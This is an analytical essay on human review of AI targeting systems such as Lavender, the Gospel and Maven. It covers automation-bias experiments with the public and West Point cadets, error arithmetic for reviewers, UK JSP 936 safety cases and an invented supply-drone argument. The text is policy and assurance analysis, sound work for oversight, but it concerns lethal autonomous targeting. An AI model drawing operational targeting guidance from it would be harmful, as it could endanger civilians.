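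Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the claim about seconds of review is probably incorrect and attribute the results to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted. They make this point in a footnote, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation. The two explanations are compatible, because commanders who accept a high rate of error have little reason to require long reviews.

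Another Israeli tool, Habsora or "the Gospel", could quickly generate hundreds of additional targets, according to the Post's investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald. The Gospel proposes places such as tunnels and rocket sites. The Jerusalem Post reports that an intelligence analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". Senior Israeli officers disagreed, however, about whether the recommendations received enough scrutiny. Asaf Lubin, a law professor and former Israeli intelligence analyst, argues in Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* that the number of targets would have made proper verification impossible.

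RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Even if everything the officers said is true, they did not say how many wrong names the reviewers rejected.

### Maven: fewer people and faster decisions

The US military's Maven Smart System uses computer vision, machine learning and data from many sources to help staff identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system gathers information about possible targets and quickly passes it to senior commanders, who make the decision. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to do in minutes what used to take hours or days, and attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

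This description includes one clear approval, by a commander. It doesn't specify who checks the software's identification before then, which other sources they consult, or how often they reject a target. These details matter more than the commander's rank, because a general may be no more likely than a junior analyst to notice a well-presented mistake.

Before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If both groups handled the same number of targets, the average target received about a hundredth as much human work with Maven. Much of the work that was eliminated may have been clerical, such as copying coordinates between computers, and automating that doesn't reduce safety. But some of the 2,000 may have noticed mistakes while doing routine jobs.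 The Army could test whether the smaller team misses more errors by giving the same faulty targets to a team of each kind and counting how many each rejects.

In the future that the revised US targeting doctrine describes, the remaining human steps may become fewer still.

### How many errors get through

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors approves 20 wrong targets, and one who catches 20% approves 80. Reviewers also reject some correct nominations. If they reject 5% of the 900 correct ones, the army loses 45 real targets.

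| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets lost | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Catches 80% of errors, rejects 5% of correct targets | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |
| Catches 20% of errors, rejects 5% of correct targets | 80 | 45 | 8.6% |
| Rejects one target in five at random | 80 | 180 | 10% |

The last two reviewers let the same number of errors through, but the last one uses no judgement, so a developer has to report both rates.

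Much longer lists may also increase the number of wrong targets that a good reviewer approves. With 10,000 nominations and the same error rates, the reviewer who catches 80% of errors would let 200 wrong targets through, twice as many as the shorter list contained before review.

A second reviewer who catches 80% of errors could reduce the 20 remaining errors to four, but only if that reviewer is as likely to catch those 20 as any others. If both reviewers see the same misleading files, the second may approve all 20.

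### Why the machine's evidence is not enough

According to Common Dreams, one of Abraham's sources said that people in Gaza sometimes passed their phones to others. Suppose a militant gives his phone to his brother. The program links the phone to the militant's old calls, gives its user a score of 92, and shows the reviewer the calls and the phone's current location. The reviewer can confirm that the calls took place and that the location is right, but the name on the screen is the militant's, and his brother now has the phone.

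A reviewer with only this evidence can catch some errors. If the program gave a high score because of calls to a pharmacy, the reviewer might see that the calls were innocent. But studying the same records for longer would not reveal that the phone had passed to someone else. To detect that, the reviewer needs a source that the error has not affected, such as a recent recording of the user's voice or a report of who is living at the address.

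Two databases don't necessarily provide independent evidence. If both copied the name of a phone's owner from the same old file, their agreement adds nothing. The Patriot batteries whose radars shared a false track had the same problem. A developer therefore has to trace each piece of evidence to its original source.

### The Navy's human–machine teaming paper

The Navy has considered human approval as a way to make AI functions less critical. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, imagine an algorithm that must tell a missile launcher from a church steeple or a hospital tower. They assume it succeeds 90% of the time and treat the other 10% as the chance of attacking a hospital or church. The 90% rate is hypothetical and matches the figure for Lavender by coincidence.

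Nagy and Miller list 31 possible causes of failure in AI systems, including mislabelled data, overreliance by operators and deception by an enemy. With at least 15 weapon functions, safety evaluators would have to assess at least 465 combinations. Nagy and Miller therefore look for places where a person could intervene, so that engineers no longer have to check the function's code. MIL-STD-882E allows this only if the function reaches a high enough software control category (SCC), where a higher number means less autonomy.

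Nagy and Miller's method is a form of the Interdependency Analysis that Nagy later recommended to contractors. Analysts list tasks in a table and colour-code how well the machine or person can do each one: green for reliable, yellow for less than perfectly reliable, orange for some ability but not enough, and red for none. Nagy and Miller admit that the colours are subjective.

They apply the method to the invented delivery robots. The operator's screen has seven functions that reduce autonomy, including cancelling a delivery, taking manual control and replacing the learned recogniser with a traditional method. They propose that a person on the loop should check the recipient's identity "as seen by the robot", so the person would depend on the same camera as the recogniser.

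Nagy and Miller recognise part of this problem. They call the final approval "meaningless" if users lack confidence in how well the algorithm handles real conditions, and they want the screen to show how the algorithm has filled gaps in its data. This would help a user notice a weak estimate, but much of the information would come from the algorithm itself, and an operator who gained confidence from it could still be wrong. The paper offers a method for finding where to put a human operator, but it reports no trial in which operators tried to catch the 10%, so it gives no evidence of how well they would perform there.

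### Experiments with the public and with cadets

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an online experiment that tested for both in 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

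Participants had to decide from features such as wing shape whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After giving a first answer, they usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice would be right.

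People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Their predicted rate was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer is not always a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

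Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. For the main comparison, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to find the right answer.

| Result in rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
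|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Classed as rejecting correct advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

These percentages cover both right and wrong advice from the AI. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers predicted that cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

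The result is encouraging, but training in AI may not be the cause. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public, and people who are good at a task need less help. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. They also tested the public in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets were students taking a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit, not officers under pressure to produce targets.

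The 44% for rejected advice is probably much too high, which weakens it as evidence of algorithm aversion. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who gave the right answer, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would have counted as rejecting correct advice.

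The same method of counting affects the 8.3%. If a cadet and the AI made the same mistake, the cadet had no reason to switch and would not have counted as following bad advice. In a real review, the cadet would approve the target. The 8.3% therefore doesn't measure the share of errors that cadets would miss.

Some people seem to reject good advice. In the nine-country study, people who had got every practice round wrong still kept their first answers nearly three-quarters of the time after receiving AI advice. In many of those rounds the AI would have agreed with them, but in others they probably missed a chance to correct a mistake. Kahn and colleagues also regard USS Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, because the crew acted against what its computer correctly showed. That example is weaker, since the crew may have misread the display rather than distrusted it.

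### What makes the check better

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs encourage people to question a machine's output and verify it independently. This supports giving reviewers separate data. The machine's own explanations are a poor substitute, because simplistic or mentally demanding ones can increase misplaced trust. For example, a screen that explains a high score with "frequent contact with a known militant" might reassure a reviewer that the man with his brother's phone was scored correctly.

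Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. An analyst might label a vehicle in a photograph "farm lorry" before learning that the software has called it a missile launcher. The analyst must then resolve the disagreement instead of looking for signs that the software is right. Both aircraft experiments used this order, but neither compared it with showing the AI's answer first, so they don't measure the benefit. Their results may not apply to target lists such as Lavender's, whose reviewers reportedly began with the machine's conclusion.

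Even if the software's score is hidden, reviewers of a target list know that the software nominated everything on it. The organisers could mix in places that it did not nominate, so that reviewers can no longer tell from the list which places it nominated.

Planted errors can serve the same purpose and also measure performance. The evidence that they improve vigilance is indirect. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 200 good targets in a row may stop looking for a bad one, and planted errors would interrupt such runs. They need strict safeguards, because a fake target that reached a real weapon would be a disaster. Ordinary software should remove every planted target before the approved list leaves the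 review room.

More time should help a reviewer who has something to check, but it doesn't help one who has only misleading records to study. In the nine-country study, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But in those rounds they had less time and also saw only parts of the aircraft, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of haste.

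Reviewers must also be able to reject targets. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reports what officers told the Guardian. They said that several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser had to sign it off, but that after 7 October commanders shouted at them to bring more targets. One said that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". This is testimony, not an experiment, but it shows how commanders could undo every other improvement, because a reviewer with good data and ten minutes to spare may still approve a doubtful target if rejecting it brings a reprimand.

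### What to measure before claiming credit for the operator

A developer should test operators' review on files with known correct answers. In a hypothetical trial, trained reviewers examine the same 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong, under three arrangements. Each arrangement uses different reviewers, so nobody remembers the answers from an earlier one.

| What the reviewers have | Errors caught, of 100 | Correct targets rejected, of 900 |
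|---|---|---|
| The software's answer and evidence, for 20 seconds | 20 | 18 |
| The software's answer and evidence, for 10 minutes | 45 | 36 |
| A separate source for 10 minutes, then the software's answer | 80 | 45 |

In this example, the operator catches 25 more errors with extra time, and another 35 with both the separate source and the change of order. Only the third arrangement would support a claim by the developer that the operator stops most errors, and the developer would have to show that the army will use it. Under the first arrangement, the operator approves every target but leaves the software's decisions almost unchanged.

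To find out why reviewers miss errors, the developer could give another group the same evidence and the same amount of time, but not the software's answer. If this group misjudges only 15 of the 100 difficult files and the group that sees the answer misjudges 55, the answer is misleading people. If both groups misjudge about 55, the evidence is misleading or too thin, and the reviewers need another source of evidence.

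Planting more errors also gives a more precise estimate of the share that reviewers catch. If they catch 40 out of 50, their true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. If they catch 400 out of 500, the range narrows to between 76% and 83%. The planted errors should resemble those the software makes, because reviewers who can spot a hospital labelled as a tank may still miss that a phone has a new owner.

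As with swarms, the developer should run part of the trial at the busiest expected rate and part after reviewers have worked for several hours. Once the system is in use, the army should record how long each review takes, how many nominations each reviewer rejects, and how often a commander overrules a rejection. If a reviewer approves everything, planted errors can help show whether the list is excellent or the reviewer has stopped checking it.

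Improving the software can change the share of its errors that reviewers catch. Suppose retraining reduces the wrong nominations from 100 in 1,000 to 20. If reviewers still caught 80%, four would get through. But if they began to trust the better software and caught only 40%, 12 would get through. That is fewer than the 20 that got through before retraining, but three times as many as the developer would have predicted without testing the reviewers again.

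## The British safety case: documenting why a function may act alone

British developers of a military system write a safety case, which is a written, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. In the US, a function's category under MIL-STD-882E largely determines which analyses and tests the team must complete. A British team has more freedom to choose its arguments and evidence, but it must convince whoever will own the risk.

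The main rules for AI are in JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which covers everything from personnel software to weapons. Teams must include the particular risks of AI in the wider safety case. Where appropriate, they must also comply with two older standards, Defence Standard 00-056 for the safety of whole systems and 00-055 for software. The only AI that 00-055 covers is machine learning, so teams using other kinds may have to work out extra steps themselves. The ministry calls JSP 936 "the aiming point or ideal end state" and advises teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

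### Who owns the risk and who approves it

A duty holder is the person who accepts a risk to life. *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, a 2024 naval engineering conference paper by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, explains that greater risks need more senior duty holders. A ship's commanding officer can manage minor risks but has to pass major ones to someone more senior. Duty holders try to keep every risk as low as reasonably practicable.

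JSP 936 adds a separate approval for ethical risk, which includes physical harm as well as matters such as discrimination.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, a senior civil servant, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The part of the ministry that runs the project |

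Each major organisation within the ministry must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance. All have now done so, according to UK Defence Journal's summary of the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

The rating reflects the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. This gives developers an incentive to add an operator, similar to the one in the US safety standard. Suppose a target recogniser would be a critical risk by itself but only a moderate one with a reviewer who catches its errors. If the team assumes the reviewer will catch them, it can get the risk approved within its own organisation. But if the reviewer approves everything, the risk is still critical, and someone outside the organisation should have decided whether to accept it.

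### What a team must record about human involvement

JSP 936 has no single entry for why a function has to act alone. Teams should record why they chose AI over existing technology for any component with a major risk or worse, and get that reasoning agreed. But a good reason for using AI may not be a reason for autonomy. The case for autonomy has to come from several other requirements, all of them compulsory:

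- an analysis of which tasks people do and which the AI does, in every mode and at every level of autonomy;
- a statement of where people are involved and who is accountable, for each agreed use, which the team re-examines if the use changes;
- measures that limit the AI's behaviour, for example by place, time or function;
- performance targets for the conditions in which the AI will work, and evidence that it meets them;
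- a demonstration that it behaves safely when it receives inputs outside its intended design.

A team could meet all five requirements without explaining why an operator couldn't approve each action. The Navy's task list is better here because it explicitly includes that question.

JSP 936 usefully recommends that when AI advises an operator, teams identify the operator's other sources of information and where those sources come from. For a target list like Lavender's, this would show whether reviewers had any evidence besides the program's own.

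The current version of JSP 936 appears to be 1.1, from November 2024. In April 2026, AGORA, a database of AI policies, still listed it as the enacted version in its entry *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the Defence AI Centre published further guidance in 2026, the *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, which indicates how the ministry expects suppliers to design AI and provide evidence for it.

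The second part of JSP 936 contains a toolkit for assessing ethical risk. According to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying an ethics tool for defence projects, it was not public in mid-2025. Outsiders can therefore see that risks rated critical go to the second permanent under-secretary, but not how teams decide which risks are critical.

### The debate over letting AI choose targets

At the end of May 2026, Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to remove the human from the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries would not accept the same limits. He also said that some British missile systems can already find and attack targets with limited human intervention, according to the Greek business site ot.gr (2026). Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) presents the debate as being about whether to lift "requirements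 that humans should always choose targets".

The published policy is looser than Carns's position. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which could allow software to choose a target in some circumstances. Carns said his position did not contradict the policy, and on this reading he was right. The British wording is as hard to enforce as the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the US directive.

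Ministers have not announced a change to the wording. In March, Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) reported that the ministry still claimed to have "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon". In early December another minister, Luke Pollard, repeated the commitment to context-appropriate human involvement, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*.

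Spending has outpaced the policy. The ministry has contracted 26 companies to develop software that helps commanders make targeting decisions. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) puts planned spending on autonomous systems at more than $6.6 billion by 2030, and argues for mandatory testing and more transparency. More teams will therefore have to decide what "context-appropriate" means for each function, and a safety case is a good place to record the answer.

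### Does the capability need autonomy at all?

Spayne is a Royal Navy weapons engineer who specialises in mine disposal, and his paper reports preliminary conclusions from research that the Navy funded. He and his colleagues think that developers often use autonomy when a simpler system would be enough. They use the example of a fire on a ship to distinguish automatic, automated and autonomous systems. An automatic system sounds an alarm when a detector senses smoke. An automated one combines readings of heat and smoke according to a fixed table, and turns on a spray if both are high. An autonomous one might take into account the crew's positions, a leaking fuel valve and the ship's mission, and then seal the compartment and flood it with gas, killing the engineers inside to save the ship.

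The researchers interviewed 20 people from the ministry and industry, most of whom confused automated systems with autonomous ones. The distinction matters for a safety case because engineers can check every row of an automated system's fixed table, but they can't check everything an autonomous system might do.

British authorities certify equipment as "safe to operate" and train people to "operate safely", much as a car needs a roadworthiness test and its driver needs a licence. A highly autonomous system does some of the driver's job, but the people who train drivers don't know how to examine a neural network's training data. Spayne and colleagues therefore propose a third form of approval, "safe to operate itself safely".

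Their model has six steps:

1. Prepare the organisation and set the main requirements.
2. Map the systems, people and surroundings that the new system will affect.
3. Assess the risks, including how well an operator could take control when the level of autonomy changes.
4. Decide whether to continue, given the cost, and which parts of the system need autonomy, if any.
5. Monitor the system during development and in service.
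6. Plan how to withdraw it and dispose of its data.

A system that passes the fourth step can enter service with interim accreditation. It gains full accreditation only after a long record of safe use, and can lose it at any time.

The fourth step is to ask which aspects of the system need autonomy, so it applies at the level of the single function. But it comes rather late. By then the organisation has already prepared to receive "an Autonomous System", and the people who did that work may be reluctant to accept that a non-autonomous one would do. It would be better to ask the question at the start and again once the team understands the risks.

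The paper does not list the questions for the fourth step, set a threshold for passing it or apply the model to a real system. In 2024 the researchers were still validating the model through interviews with duty holders, commanding officers, developers and others. Interviews can reveal steps that are missing or impractical, but they cannot establish that using the model would stop a bad project. The researchers could learn more by giving teams the early documents from past projects and checking whether the teams can use the model to identify the projects that failed.

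Spayne and colleagues also conclude that buying systems that normally operate autonomously is not currently viable, because assurance costs so much. That conclusion seems too broad for narrow functions such as the cheap terminal guidance on Ukrainian drones, although assuring this guidance to British standards would add to its price. Their advice to treat autonomy as a temporary state is more persuasive. Their interviewees agreed that operators should be able to turn autonomy up and down like the volume on a radio, so a ship might run itself only when the crew had to leave or could no longer act.

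### Limiting what each part may decide

Tony Gillespie, an engineer at University College London, offers a way to build such limits into a design in *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022). He starts from a legal requirement that an inquiry must be able to trace every decision to an identifiable person or role-holder. He divides the system into "nodes", each of which may be a person, a machine or both, and arranges them in levels under a human team leader. Every node has an "authorised power", the set of actions it may take without referring to the node above, and it may take no other actions.

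A hypothetical drone carries medical supplies to soldiers near the front. The motor controller may change the speed of the rotors, the route planner may steer anywhere inside an agreed corridor, and the landing function may choose a spot within 50 metres of a point the operator marked. If the landing function finds no clear spot, it passes the problem to the route planner. The planner has no authority to choose another landing point either, so the problem goes to the operator. A node that finds no safe action must switch to a fail-safe mode and inform the other nodes.

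As with the safety monitors for unmanned aircraft, a node can contain an unpredictable neural network as long as something reliable limits its actions. Each limit also gives the safety case a claim that engineers can test.

But a node refers a decision upwards only when it detects that the decision exceeds its authority. If the landing function classifies a soldier in long grass as bare ground, it will land without referring the decision. Referral also requires a working link, a person with time to answer and enough information for a sensible decision. Gillespie adds that machine learning can change how a node behaves, so that the level above gets an unexpected response. His method makes clear who is responsible for an accident, but it prevents accidents only if the limits are tight enough.

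### An argument for letting a drone land alone

A safety case breaks a claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the supply drone's developers claim that if the video link has been down for ten seconds, the landing function may act without approval in daylight and within 50 metres of the marked point. The table uses invented figures to show how they might defend this claim.

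| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Need: urgent supplies would not arrive if the drone had to wait for the link | Jamming cut the link before landing on 70 of 200 flights | On 60 of those 70 flights, the link returned within two minutes and the drone had enough battery to wait |
| Operator alternatives: nobody on the ground could approve the landing instead | Soldiers at the landing point managed to signal with a coded lamp in only 11 of 40 trials, because they had to stay under cover | Soldiers succeed in most trials with a simpler signal, such as a coloured panel they lay out beforehand |
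| Performance: the drone hits a person in fewer than 1 in 10,000 landings | Someone was under the drone in 1 landing in 50, and the function missed nobody in 600 test scenes with people in them | The function misses soldiers in camouflage, or people stand under the drone more often than the developers assumed |
| Fallback: if the function finds no clear spot, the drone flies home | The drone returned safely in 300 trials with obstructed landing points, dirty cameras or strong wind | In one trial the drone has too little battery to return and lands anyway |

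The third sub-claim needs some arithmetic. When a test produces no failures in *n* independent trials, engineers can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. With 600 scenes, the function probably misses fewer than 1 person in 200. Since someone is under the drone in 1 landing in 50, the rate of accidents should be below

1/50 × 1/200 = 1/10,000

To show this directly, the developers would need about 30,000 landings without an accident. The argument lets them avoid most of those landings, but only if its assumptions hold. Hungry or wounded soldiers, for example, might hurry towards a supply drone. If someone were under it in 1 landing in 5, the same calculation would support a rate no better than 1 accident in 1,000 landings.

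If the developers found that the link usually returned within two minutes, they could keep the claim by making the drone wait two minutes before landing on its own. The function would then act without approval on 10 of 200 flights instead of 70.

They might also notice that jamming, their reason for letting the drone land alone, could make it exceed their limits. An enemy who jams the video link may also jam or falsify satellite navigation, and the drone could then land 300 metres from the marked point while its records show it within 50. The safety case therefore needs another sub-claim, that the drone can find its position by other means, such as comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground.

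JSP 936 allows a team to argue that AI is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. Here the developers would have to choose the comparison carefully. Almost any function would look safe compared with a pilot who has no video, because that pilot would land very badly. The realistic alternative is a drone that flies home with its supplies. That endangers nobody under the drone, but a wounded soldier may die without the supplies.

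### Arguments and lists of tasks

A team could complete the Navy's task on autonomy for this drone by writing that jamming prevents an operator from approving the landing. An auditor might never learn that the link usually came back. The argument makes this omission easier to notice, because to support the claim about need, the team has to explain why the drone can't wait for the link to come back.

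The people who write a safety case usually know which conclusion they want. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe. His report led to the present system of duty holders. Developers can reduce the risk of such bias by writing down, before they run the tests, what evidence would defeat each claim, and by paying someone independent to look for it.

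A list of tasks protects against a different mistake, that of leaving out an awkward subject. The drone's four sub-claims don't mention where the training pictures came from, but the Navy's tasks would have required the team to examine the pictures. Lists are also easier to audit, because two auditors will usually agree on whether a team has carried out a test but may disagree on whether an argument is convincing.

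The two approaches can work together. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process for the Pentagon that begins with the claim that the whole system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Developers divide this into smaller claims and decide what evidence each one needs and who will review it. They then test the system, fix the problems they find and repeat the tests until the reviewers accept the case. Existing work on safety, cybersecurity and legal compliance can supply much of the evidence. For example, a functional hazard analysis written for MIL-STD-882E could support the drone's performance claim, so the team would not have to write a second analysis.

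Kapusta and colleagues argue that separate reviews can miss dangers that fall between them. Cybersecurity testers might look for familiar weaknesses in a robot's software while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both might fail to test whether a misleading pattern in front of the camera could make the robot swerve into someone. A claim that the robot will not hit people covers both subjects, but somebody still has to think of the pattern in order to test for it.

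The framework leaves its users to decide what level of risk is acceptable and how to assess it. The paper reports no trial of the framework, and Kapusta and colleagues accept that programmes will need more detail before they can apply it. They also want it to speed up the fielding of AI, which may put pressure on the reviewers who decide whether to accept each case.

Under the framework, a system keeps its approval only while it stays within its scope, remains effective and poses acceptable risks. JSP 936 likewise requires teams to monitor an AI's performance in use. For the supply drone, that means recording how often people stand at the landing point and every injury or near miss. Such records may be hard to obtain for weapons. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without those records, a team could keep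 relying on a claim about civilian casualties that events had already disproved.
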